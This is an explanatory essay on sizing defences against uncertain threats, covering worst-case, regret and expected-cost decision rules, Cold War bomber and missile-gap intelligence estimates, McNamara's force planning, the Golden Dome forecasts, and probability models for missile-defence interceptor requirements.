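# Sizing defences against an adversary whose capabilities and access are unknown

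## The planning problem and the rules for deciding under uncertainty

Sizing a defence means deciding how many interceptors, shelters, guards, patrols or other protections to buy against an attack. Planners usually have to decide before they know who will attack, how strongly or from where, because most defences take years to design and build. Governments face this problem in air and missile defence and in setting the overall size of their armed forces. AI developers face a version of it when they decide, before a model's abilities are clear, which safeguards to build and how much safety work to do. Statisticians, economists and military analysts worked out most of the formal tools for such decisions in the 1940s and 1950s, some of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force.

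A planner starts from a *threat model*, a set of stated assumptions about who may attack, with what, from where and why. *Capability* is what an attacker can do once in a position to strike, which depends on its numbers, weapons and skill. *Access* means the positions from which it can strike, which depend on its range and bases, the entry points it can find, and any insiders who help it. The planner uses these assumptions to work out a *requirement*, the quantity of defences needed to meet the stated threat. *Lead time* is the time between ordering a defence and being able to use it.

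An adversary's capability and access can change separately. Kahn and Mann's RAND memorandum *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957) describes a town in a swamp with a single road across it. A fort on the road protects the town fairly well, since an enemy must either attack the fort or risk the swamp. If somebody builds another road, the fort on its own becomes almost useless, even though it looks as massive as before and the enemy has no more soldiers. Capability can also increase sharply while access stays the same. By 1957 one B-36 bomber could carry a single bomb with more explosive energy than all the bombs that aircraft on both sides carried in the Second World War, but this did not increase the bomber's range.

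Kahn and Mann also use the B-36 to show how a long lead time affects a plan. Its designers worked during the Second World War and expected it to carry high explosives against Germany, and later Japan, with propeller-driven fighters as the main danger. None of the analyses behind their trade-offs among range, weight, altitude and speed allowed for atomic bombs, the Soviet Union as the enemy, jet fighters and guided missiles, or overseas bases and refuelling. Any one of those changes might have destroyed the bomber's value or increased it enormously.

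A requirement is closer to the result of a calculation with assumed inputs than to a fact about the enemy. Sienkiewicz argues in *Observations on the Impact of Uncertainty in Strategic Analysis* that analysts of strategic forces must assume values for many unknowns, from the behaviour of national leaders to the technical characteristics of weapons, just to make the problem calculable, and that political leaders cannot necessarily make the same assumptions.

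### Known odds, disputed odds and a thinking opponent

Planners can estimate the odds of some uncertain events. If trials show that an interceptor hits seven times in ten, a planner can calculate how many to buy for a given level of safety. Kahn and Mann call this statistical uncertainty, the kind that fair gambling devices produce, and they think it does little more than complicate the calculations.

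Nobody has trial data on whether a rival will own 50 or 1,000 hydrogen bombs in ten years. Kahn and Mann call this "real uncertainty"; later writers mostly say "deep uncertainty". Kahn and Mann write that one person can perhaps assign a personal probability to such an outcome, but a group of officials will rarely agree on the number. Usually the group can at best set limits within which most reasonable people think it lies. The idea predates RAND. Ellsberg recounts in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that the economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent. In *Uncertainty, Policy Analysis and Statistics*, Hodges (1988) counted risk as only one of three main types of uncertainty in statistical work, and found that no school of statistics had a comprehensive framework for all three.

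When an opponent reacts to the defence, the odds of each kind of attack depend on which defence the planner chooses. The planner can still expect some protection on clear days from an air defence that fails in bad weather, if the attacker cannot choose the weather. A defence that fails at night is worth much less, because the attacker can wait for dark, unless waiting puts him at a disadvantage. The rules below assume that the planner's purchase does not change the size of the threat, so opponents who observe the defence before they strike need separate treatment.

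### A threat that requires 40 units or 100

Suppose one unit of defence costs 1, and the threat will turn out to require either 40 units or 100. Each missing unit results in damage worth 4, and lead times are too long to buy more units once the threat appears. If a planner buys *x* units, somewhere between 40 and 100, the total cost is *x* if the threat is small and *x* + 4(100 − *x*), or 400 − 3*x*, if it is large. Buying fewer than 40 or more than 100 raises the cost in both cases.

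| Units bought | Cost if 40 needed | Cost if 100 needed | Regret if 40 needed | Regret if 100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 280 | 0 | 180 |
| 85 | 85 | 145 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

A worst-case planner considers only the higher of the two costs for each purchase. Between 40 and 100 units, the higher cost is at least 400 − 3*x*, which falls by 3 with each added unit. So this planner buys 100 units and pays 100 whatever happens.

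*Regret* is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the threat that actually appears. A planner who knew the threat in advance would pay 40 against the small one and 100 against the large one. Regret is therefore *x* − 40 if the threat is small and (400 − 3*x*) − 100, or 300 − 3*x*, if it is large. The first rises with *x* and the second falls, so the maximum regret is lowest when *x* − 40 = 300 − 3*x*. This gives *x* = 85 and a regret of 45 for either threat.

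To minimise expected cost, the planner also needs the probability *p* that the threat is large. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*x* + *p*(400 − 3*x*), or 400*p* + (1 − 4*p*)*x*. Each extra unit raises the expected cost when *p* is below 0.25, so the planner buys 40, and lowers it when *p* is above 0.25, so the planner buys 100. At exactly 0.25, every purchase from 40 to 100 has an expected cost of 100. The threshold of 0.25 is the cost of a unit divided by the cost of being one unit short.

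So three planners with the same facts can order 100, 85 and 40. Theory does not determine which order is best. Sniedovich observes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the worst-case rule, that experts remain divided over even small tables like this one.

### Planning for the worst case

Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case rule, also called minimax or maximin, to statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) thought it generally reasonable when prior probabilities do not exist or the decision-maker does not know them. The rule needs no probabilities, but it does need a list of possible cases, which is hard to draw up when the adversary's capabilities and access are unknown.

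In the example, the largest requirement on the list determines the size of the order. If a threat requiring 160 units were added, however far-fetched, the planner would buy 160. If the 100 were removed, the order would drop to 40. The damage from a shortfall hardly matters. If a missing unit cost 1.01 instead of 4, the worst-case planner would still buy 100, spending 60 more than the minimum order to reduce the worst possible total cost from 100.6 to 100. Lists can also be wrong because planners are careless about what an enemy can afford. Kahn and Mann complain that in one analysis the enemy puts most of its national product into aircraft, in another it spends the same money on atomic energy, and in a third it spends the money again on defences.

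Sniedovich gives an example of how conservative the worst-case rule can be. Five projects would protect a public facility from natural disasters. The most expensive costs $12 million and prevents all damage in all five scenarios. The next most expensive costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four scenarios, but allows $7 million of damage in the fifth. The worst-case rule picks the $12 million project, which doubles the cost in four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth, where the cheaper project's cost and damage total $13 million.

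The worst-case rule can also lead a planner to ignore evidence. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, imagines someone who wonders whether a ladder is sound, when the loss from a fall is ten times the small price of a new one. A person who cares only about the worst outcome throws the old ladder away, even if tests tend to show that it is sound. The same happens with intelligence about the 40-or-100 threat. Suppose a free report is right about the threat nine times in ten. If the threat is large, the cost is at least 100, and any plan to buy fewer units after a reassuring report raises the average cost in that case above 100. The worst-case planner therefore orders 100 units regardless of the report.

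One defence of the rule, which Sniedovich allows, is that its extra cost can be seen as an insurance premium. That is reasonable if the buyer knows the price. Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) reports that even critics accept the rule against a conscious adversary, who can be expected to pick whatever hurts most. Defence planners do face such an adversary, but this supports the rule less than it seems to, because an attacker that chooses where and when to use its forces did not necessarily build them to raise this defender's costs.

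Sniedovich takes a compromise from a 1952 paper by Hodges and Lehmann. The planner considers only choices whose worst case is within a fixed margin of the best achievable worst case, then picks among them using a rough guess at the odds. If the planner will tolerate a worst-case bill of 130 instead of 100, any purchase of 90 units or more qualifies. If the planner guesses that the large threat has one chance in ten, the planner buys 90.

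### Minimising the largest regret

According to Luce and Raiffa, Savage suggested the regret rule in 1951 as an improvement on Wald's. The regret rule does use evidence. If the same nine-in-ten report is available, a planner can buy 50 units when it indicates the small threat and 100 when it indicates the large one, which reduces the largest average regret from 45 to 15.

In his modest defence of the rule, Savage imagines a friend who urges another choice, based on long experience or a broker's tip. Savage replies that he respects the tip, but he can see the most he could lose by his own choice, and the friend's choice might lose many times as much. He thought this argument persuasive only when the largest possible regret is small compared with what the other serious options put at risk. Here the largest possible regret, 45, is small compared with the 180 at risk in buying 40 units, but not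 very small compared with the 60 at risk in buying 100, so the condition is half met.

The rule also ignores how plausible each outcome is. Savage himself gives the counterexample of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimising the largest regret means tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, though nearly anyone at the time would have bet against obsolescence. Likewise, without a report, the regret planner buys 85 units whether the large threat has a one-in-a-thousand chance or is almost certain.

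The lasting objection, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose a contractor offers only two packages, 85 units and 100. The lowest bill against the small threat is then 85, so the larger package has a regret of at most 15, while the smaller one has a regret of 45 against the large threat. The planner takes 100. If the contractor adds a package of 40, the lowest bill against the small threat drops to 40, the regrets return to those in the table, and the planner switches from 100 to 85 without wanting the 40. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for duck.

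He did not think the objection fatal, because he had offered the rule only as a rule of thumb for situations where the best act cannot be found. The switch even looks natural when a committee is choosing, since 85 units is a compromise only if someone, such as a budget office, can seriously propose 40. Politics may explain some of the rule's appeal. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected decision-makers who may have to justify themselves afterwards, and add that RAND's policy analysts use it a lot.

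### Minimising expected cost

Unlike the other two rules, expected cost takes account of how likely each threat is, but *p* may have no basis. Luce and Raiffa show that treating the cases as equally likely does not solve this, because the answer then depends on how the analyst divides them up. With two cases, the large threat has a probability of 0.5, and the planner buys 100. If the analyst splits the small threat into four variants, one for each base it might come from, the large threat becomes one case in five, with a probability of 0.2, and the planner buys 40.

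People may also lack a usable probability. The *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* describes drawing a ball from 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. For a $100 prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference fits a belief that red is more likely than black, and the second fits the opposite belief. An official who chooses this way has no single *p* to give an analyst.

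Savage held that individuals do have personal probabilities, but he admitted that many are vague. A vague probability can still be enough to make a decision. Kahn and Mann recommend a break-even analysis, in which the planner finds the assumption at which two options perform equally well, then asks people whether the truth lies above or below it. In the example, the officials need to agree only on whether *p* exceeds 0.25. The other rules do not entirely remove the need for such a judgement. Wald showed that, under general conditions, a worst-case choice also minimises expected cost against the least favourable odds, and the planner who buys 100 here makes the same choice as someone who puts the probability of the large threat above 0.25. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting the worst and best outcomes by a fixed degree of pessimism, a rule that M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion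 of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) takes up again. With only two cases, the pessimism weight plays the same role as *p*, and the order changes from 40 to 100 at the same value of 0.25.

Break-even analysis fails when the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. Savage offered a version of the regret rule for such groups. Each member uses their own odds to work out how much more a choice would cost than their favourite, and the group minimises the largest of these figures. If one adviser puts the probability of the large threat at 0.1 and another at 0.5, the first wants 40 units and the second wants 100. At 77.5 units, each expects to bear 22.5 more in cost than with their favourite, and no other purchase leaves both better off. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many people hold each opinion.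 Nine advisers at 0.1 and one at 0.5 would still get 77.5. He also noted that members might lie. If the first adviser claims to think the large threat impossible, the purchase falls to 70 units.

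## Estimating a threat that cannot be observed

The planner in the example knew that the threat would require either 40 units or 100. Real planners get such figures from intelligence analysts, who seldom see all of an opponent's present force and can never see the force it will have when the defence is ready.

Analysts usually build an estimate in stages. They start with the weapons they have observed in flight tests, parades or photographs of bases. They then work out how many more the opponent could make and deploy, judge how many its leaders want, and project the total to the date that matters to the planner. The CIA (1961) followed roughly this order in setting out a June 1961 estimate of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), moving from test-range activity to production and deployment, then to Soviet decisions and future force levels. Access needs a separate estimate. CIA's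 *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), for example, has annexes on the performance of Soviet long-range bombers and the bases they could use.

### Counting bombers at an air display

American fears of a "bomber gap" grew out of a Moscow air display in July 1955, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls a classic case of deterrence on the cheap. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same 10 long-range bombers seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, making them look like at least 20. Because no air force can fly all its aircraft at once, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in the inventory at normal serviceability rates. The allowance for grounded aircraft was sensible, but it doubled a figure that was already twice too high. Analysts later overestimated how fast Soviet factories were building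 bombers, and an error in the production rate adds to the overestimate with each year projected.

Photographs from American U-2 spy planes corrected the error. In July 1956 the planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found none of the new jet bombers that the Americans called Bisons. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* said the intelligence agencies could probably agree at once on an interim figure of fewer than 50 Bisons and 50 Bears, the other new heavy bomber, in operational units. But the paper treated the future make-up of the force as a more important question, which needed at least several more months of evidence. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, analysts had concluded by 1958 that Soviet leaders had probably given up a rapid build-up with these models. The gap never opened, and a late-1966 *Draft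 Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on strategic forces puts the Soviet force at 150 to 165 heavy bombers, against 600 American ones.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and in 1959 its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, traces how analysts interpreted the test and Khrushchev's statement, and the mistakes they made at every stage.

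The best direct evidence came from missile tests, which can show that a missile works but not how many its owner will buy. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 further Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by its August meeting the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel rightly concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. But because the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and showed no sign of a successor, the panel also assumed they would deploy it. In fact they had decided to field very few, because although the SS-6 flew well, crews could not keep its super-cold fuel in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities.

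Analysts based the low end of their production forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. Factory capacity sets an upper limit on the size of a force, but the Soviets stayed far below that limit.

The search for launch sites should have raised more doubt about the forecast of a large Soviet deployment than it did. By April 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range. Based on the American missile programme, CIA analysts estimated that a large deployment on the forecast schedule would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have left traces. Air Force intelligence concluded instead that the United States was failing to collect the evidence. Nobody could rule this out, because U-2 flights had missed large areas of the Soviet Union.

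With so little evidence, the forecast depended heavily on what analysts thought the Soviets wanted. The Air Force's intelligence chief, James Walsh, believed they wanted decisive superiority. Most other agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to be able to strike first. That disagreement, more than any over evidence, explains why their figures for mid-1963 differ in the table below. Later analysis put the true number of launchers in mid-1963 at 91.

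| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of main range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | About 250 | Agreed with main forecast |

The forecast for mid-1961 was worse. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by then, and there were 4.

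Parkinson and Potter note that the August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, said in a later WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the Air Force had misread scant data in good faith. The two accounts are compatible, since people with an interest in a large threat can sincerely read thin evidence as showing one.

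By September 1961, three kinds of new evidence had led the US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of current Soviet ICBM strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. In October 1960 a missile exploded at the test range and killed the head of the Soviet rocket forces. Analysts gradually worked out that it had been a new type, the SS-7, which weakened the assumption that the SS-6 would be the main weapon. In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, that the great ICBM programme was practically nonexistent. Satellites had returned their first usable photographs in August 1960, and in the summer of 1961 their photographs showed two ICBM complexes.

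*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961) reproduces the September text, which gives the reasoning behind the new projection. For the low figure, analysts started from 10 launchers and assumed that the Soviets had six complexes under construction and would begin two more by the end of the year. At eight launchers per complex, the total is 74, or about 75. For the high figure, they started from 25 launchers and assumed twelve complexes, for a total of 121, or about 125. They also assumed that the time to build a site would fall to about 18 months.

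This forecast was right partly because it covered a short period. Most of the launchers that could be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction already, or nearly so, and satellites could find construction sites. The analysts gave no number beyond that date because they thought Soviet leaders might not have decided on one, in which case no spy could have reported it.

### Planning for more than the expected threat

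McNamara recalled finding, within weeks of taking office, that the missile gap favoured the United States, which had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300 or so. He still wanted a large margin. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it", because the country could not risk having too few, according to part of a conversation printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

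By 1966 Robert McNamara had a more discriminating method. In his memorandum on strategic forces, he first tested American forces against the expected threat. They had to absorb a surprise attack by every available Soviet weapon and still destroy Soviet society, a standard he called Assured Destruction. He then tested them against two "higher-than-expected" threats, a very heavy Soviet missile defence with more than 4,000 interceptors by 1972 and a force of accurate missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. The worst case he thought worth guarding against combined the two. To meet it, he recommended new Poseidon missiles for 31 submarines and devices to help American warheads get through defences.

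The worst-case rule depends on which cases the planner lists, and McNamara limited the list by cost and technical feasibility. He estimated that the combined threat would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years, some 40 per cent more than it was spending on strategic forces. He judged any more extreme threat too expensive and too far beyond Soviet technology to justify buying more. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he called a case limited in this way the "worst plausible case". Costing the threat guards against a mistake that annoyed Kahn and Mann, in which an analyst lets the enemy spend the same money several times.

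The margin soon proved useful, because the agencies had begun to underestimate the Soviet build-up. In November 1965 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have a total of 300 to 360 SS-9s and SS-11s, its two new ICBMs, by mid-1968. A year later they forecast 450 to 540, or 50 per cent more, for the same date. McNamara gives these figures in a second draft memorandum to Johnson, on missile defence, and adds that the faster build-up was still within the higher-than-expected case on which the American programme was based.

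Like the missile gap, this error came largely from a judgement about Soviet intentions, though analysts now underestimated Soviet ambition after earlier overestimating it. In 1965 McNamara said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete (Whalen, 1967, *Systems of Nuclear Defense*). By Whalen's figures, Soviet ICBM production had already been climbing for some time, and it rose from between 30 and 40 a year in 1962 to between 110 and 120 in 1966.

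### How a cautious plan can enlarge the threat

McNamara came to believe that a defender's plans could change the threat itself, which the discussion so far has treated as independent of them. In a September 1967 speech quoted in *Action, Reaction*, he argued that American and Soviet plans influenced each other whatever either side intended, and that even "realistically potential actions" by one side triggered a response from the other. When planners on both sides respond to what the other might do, each counts the other's safety margin as part of the threat.

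In his memorandum on strategic forces, McNamara imagined a Soviet planner as cautious as an American one, who assumes that the United States strikes first and that American weapons work well. Such a planner would find that a Soviet force with the extra SS-9s, its submarine missiles and its older missiles could kill less than 10 per cent of Americans in retaliation. A force that Washington saw as an extreme threat might therefore seem inadequate to Soviet planners, who would have reason to build more.

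He quantified the argument in the memorandum on missile defence. The table shows how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first, with and without a Soviet response to the new defences. The two defence programmes also included better protection against bombers and more fallout shelters.

| American programme | Investment in missile defence | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they do |
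|---|---|---|---|
| No new defences | None | 100 million | 100 million |
| Extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Extra protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara assumed the Soviets would respond with 200 mobile missiles to the smaller programme and 650 to the larger. He considered a response virtually certain, because the Soviets also wanted to be able to destroy an attacker. A planner who ignored the response would estimate that the larger programme would save 90 million lives, when on McNamara's assumptions it would save 25 million. That is still a large number, so the table alone does not show that the defence was worthless. His case against it also relied on the Soviets' ability to add more missiles, and on his warning that the true costs might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

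Critics doubted that the Soviets were reacting to the United States at all. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the idea a "portentous tautology", and Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down. Whalen's figures partly support Brown. American spending on strategic forces fell from $11.2 billion in fiscal 1962 to $6.8 billion in fiscal 1966, while Soviet missile production roughly tripled. But missiles take years to design and build, so the Soviet increase could instead have been a late response to the American build-up of the early 1960s, which fear of a missile gap had encouraged.

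McNamara did not think that every purchase provoked a matching one. He argued that accurate American missiles forced the Soviets to spend money protecting their own, which left less for the combination he feared most. Whether a purchase increases or reduces the threat depends on what the planner buys and what the opponent is trying to preserve. American analysts were slow to consider either. CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a blind spot about how American assessments, and the policies based on them, could shape the threat being assessed. It attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

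### The case for overestimating on purpose

The argument for a deliberate overestimate is strongest when a shortage would be fatal. If the loss from each missing unit in the 40-or-100 example were 100 times the price of a unit of defence, instead of four times, the probability needed to justify the large purchase would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. McNamara thought of Assured Destruction in this way, and wanted it whatever the cost. He did not apply the same margin to forces that would limit damage in a war. He wrote that these did not need to work almost perfectly under all conditions, and should insure against the most probable risks.

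Long lead times strengthen the argument for acting before a threat is observed, but only if they exceed the warning time. McNamara expected to detect Soviet work on multiple warheads about three years before the Soviets deployed them in strength. Ten extra Poseidon submarines, even with parts diverted from other submarines in fiscal 1967, would not begin to arrive until fiscal 1971. A planner who waited for the warning would therefore be too late. McNamara still did not buy the extra submarines, because the forces he was already recommending covered the worst case he considered plausible.

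The obvious objection to buying defences early to be safe is cost, including the cost of replacing technology that becomes obsolete. In 1959 the US Army proposed to deploy a missile defence called Nike-Zeus for $13 billion to $14 billion. McNamara wrote in 1966 that if the government had agreed, it would have had to tear out and replace most of the system almost before it became operational.

Overestimating one danger can also draw attention away from others. While US officials argued about ICBMs, the Soviet Union deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet planners saw a greater need for such weapons than the analysts had supposed, and most Soviet capability to attack the United States itself lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

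Governments that overestimate a threat may give up on matching it. In his interview, McNamara said that NATO decided in 1952 that it needed 92 divisions against a possible 175 on the Soviet side. Its members would not pay for them, and by 1954 the alliance had cut the goal to 30 and planned to rely on nuclear weapons instead. McNamara believed that the West had consistently exaggerated Soviet conventional strength, and that this had increased support for the nuclear strategy, which he thought carried an unacceptable risk of nuclear war.

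These objections are weaker against a margin that the planner adds openly than against one that analysts hide in the estimate. A planner who followed McNamara's advice and doubled even the low end of the February 1960 forecast would have prepared for 700 Soviet launchers in mid-1963, nearly eight times the true number. If the analysts give their best estimate and the planner states the margin separately, officials can see what they are paying for and reduce the margin when better evidence arrives.

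### The forecast for 2035

The United States is again planning a large missile defence, called Golden Dome, against forces that do not yet exist. *Golden Dome for America* (2025), a chart released in May by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, forecasts growth in several kinds of weapon over ten years. In its forecast, China's ICBMs increase from 400 to 700, Russia's from 350 to 400, North Korea's from 10 or fewer to 50, and Iran's from none to 60. The expected growth in other weapons is faster. Land-attack cruise missiles increase from 1,000 to 5,000 for China and from 300–600 to 5,000 for Russia. The Washington Times (2025) adds the agency's figures for hypersonic missiles, which increase from 600 to as many as 4,000 for China and from 200–300 to 1,000 for Russia. The Japan Times reports that China may also have scores of nuclear-armed missiles in orbit.

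The figures have different kinds of support. The forecast for Russian ICBMs extends an existing force by about a seventh. The forecast for Iran starts from zero and relies on the possibility, as AFCEA's *The DIA Predicts Missile Threats for Next 10 Years* explains, that Iran could turn its space rockets into a usable ICBM by 2035. The SS-6 is a reason for caution about that step, because the Soviets deployed very few as weapons even though it remained the main booster of their space programme.

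PISM, a Polish institute of international affairs, points out that the agency's chart replaced a formal National Intelligence Estimate, which would have been a joint 15-year forecast by all the US intelligence agencies. The estimates of 1960 and 1961 were often wrong, but their readers could see the rival forecasts and the differing assumptions about Soviet aims behind them. The chart has only one ICBM figure for each country in 2035. PISM also reports that the administration initially estimated Golden Dome would cost $175 billion through 2028, so most of the early spending would come years before anyone could check the forecast.

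The figures were still in use in January 2026, when The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran "could field up to 60" ICBMs by 2035 and, a paragraph later, that it "will field 60". The first is an upper limit and the second is an expected threat. A planner would need to know which was meant before adding a safety margin, because an upper limit is already cautious.

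## From a threat estimate to a number of defenders

Once analysts have settled on a threat, planners have to work out how many defences are needed. For missile defence, they can start with a short probability calculation. The Stanford researcher Dean Wilkening used it in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) to judge American plans for a national defence against small missile attacks. Some defences assume no attack size, but this calculation requires a number of incoming weapons as an input.

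The *attack size*, *W*, is the number of nuclear warheads in one attack. The *kill probability*, *k*, is the chance that one defensive shot stops one warhead. The defender fires *n* shots at each warhead and wants a high *P*, the chance that no warhead gets through.

One shot misses with probability 1 − *k*. If the shots are independent, so that one miss makes another no more likely, all *n* shots miss with probability (1 − *k*)^*n*. The defence therefore stops a given warhead with probability 1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*. If the warheads' fates are independent too, it stops all of them with probability

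*P* = (1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*)^*W*

To find the requirement, the planner chooses *P* and solves for *n*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *P*^(1/*W*)) / ln(1 − *k*). The planner then rounds *n* up to a whole number and multiplies by *W*. The table gives the results for an 80 per cent chance of stopping everything, the standard in Wilkening's main example.

| Warheads | Kill probability | Shots at each | Interceptors | Actual chance of stopping all |
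|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 4 | 40 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 4 | 80 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 5 | 250 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 60 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 14 | 140 | 84% |

Rounding up to the same whole number of shots for every warhead hides some of the effect of a larger attack. Against ten warheads at a kill probability of 0.7, three shots each give only a 76 per cent chance, so the planner allows four each, or 40 interceptors. Firing four shots at three of the warheads and three at the rest would be enough, and would take only 33. Against 20 warheads the smallest adequate number is 77, more than twice as many, because each extra warhead is another chance to fail.

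The result is very sensitive to mistakes in the threat estimate. If a planner buys 40 interceptors to stop ten warheads but 20 arrive, the defender can fire only two shots at each, and the chance of stopping them all drops from 92 per cent to 15 per cent. If ten arrive but the kill probability is only 0.5, the chance is 52 per cent. If both estimates are wrong, it is 0.3 per cent. Errors of this size are ordinary; the February 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1963, for example, was about four times too high.

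A defence with a 15 per cent chance of stopping all 20 warheads would still stop about 18 on average. That might be a success against high explosives, but if the warheads were nuclear, the two that got through could destroy two cities. The Pentagon's standard in the 1990s was 95 per cent confidence of destroying 95 per cent of an attack, which Wilkening translates into only about a two-in-three chance of stopping all of 20 warheads.

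Kill probability is also hard to know before a war. Wilkening reports that designers hoped for 0.80 to 0.85 against single warheads without countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's modified Scud missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved as they fell, and the fragments confused the American Patriot defences. Early claims put Patriot's success rate at 96 per cent, but later assessments suggest a kill probability between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower. At 0.25, the 40 interceptors in the example would have a 2 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads.

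Wilkening therefore asked how well each interceptor would have to work for the planned number to be enough. The first American deployment was to have 20 interceptors, or two for each of ten warheads. Even with very good tracking, each interceptor would have needed a kill probability of about 0.92, more than the designers hoped for. Using four interceptors per warhead would have lowered the requirement to about 0.70.

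### Faults that several shots share

The formula's weakest assumption is that each shot hits or misses independently of the others. Shots at the same warhead usually rely on the same radar track, the same software and the same interceptor design, so whatever makes one miss may make them all miss.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single fault, such as a failed command centre, disables the whole defence. The chance of success is then 0.9 times the figure from the formula. With 40 interceptors against ten warheads it is 83 per cent, and with 80 it is 89.9 per cent. No number of interceptors raises it above 90 per cent. A planner who wanted 95 per cent would have to spend the money on a backup command centre.

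Wilkening considers faults that affect every shot at a warhead, and treats them as independent from one warhead to the next. A radar may fail to detect a particular warhead, or a computer may misclassify it as a decoy, and then every shot at that warhead is wasted or never fired. If each warhead has a 10 per cent chance of escaping in this way, the defence's chance of stopping all ten in an attack is at most 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, it must detect, track and correctly identify each warhead with a probability of at least 0.978. If that probability is 0.99, the defence can reach 80 per cent against at most 22 warheads, however many interceptors it has.

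Both kinds of fault let through one warhead in ten on average, in addition to those the interceptors miss. The fault in the command centre looks less serious under a standard that counts only complete success, because it does no harm nine times in ten, but the tenth time it lets all ten warheads through. A government might reasonably prefer scattered failures, even though they make a perfect defence much less likely.

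Uncertainty about the kill probability also acts like a shared fault, because the true value is the same for every shot. Suppose experts think *k* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Using the average of 0.7, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of success with 40 interceptors. But the defence almost always succeeds if *k* is 0.9, and succeeds 52 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. The real chance is therefore about 76 per cent, which is below the standard. Putting an average into the formula overstates the defence's chance of success.

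One answer is to build two layers with separate sensors, so that a warhead must get past both. If each layer stops a warhead with probability 0.97, one layer has a 5 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, while two have a 91 per cent chance. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance per warhead of a fault common to both layers, the 91 per cent drops to about a third. Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test for such faults under realistic wartime conditions.

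### Looking before firing again

So far the defender has fired every shot at a warhead at nearly the same time, which analysts call barrage fire. If there is time, the defender can instead use shoot-look-shoot, which means firing, checking whether the warhead has survived, and firing again only if it has. This saves interceptors because most warheads do not need the later shots.

Atkinson and Kress give a way to calculate the number of shots saved in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*. With a kill probability of 0.7, a defender who fires one shot has to fire again at 30 per cent of warheads. If the second salvo has three shots, the defender fires an average of 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 shots per warhead. Each plan below allows up to four shots per warhead, so each has the same 0.8 per cent probability of letting a warhead through.

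| Firing plan | Average interceptors per warhead | Warheads that use up a stock of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Four at once | 4.0 | 25 |
| One, look, then three | 1.9 | About 53 |
| One, look, one, look, then two | 1.48 | About 68 |

The first look brings most of the saving. Atkinson and Kress suggest that a defender should invest in the radar and command systems needed for one look, but that paying for further looks may not be worthwhile. They also prove that, for a given maximum number of shots, each salvo in the most economical plan is at least as large as the one before it.

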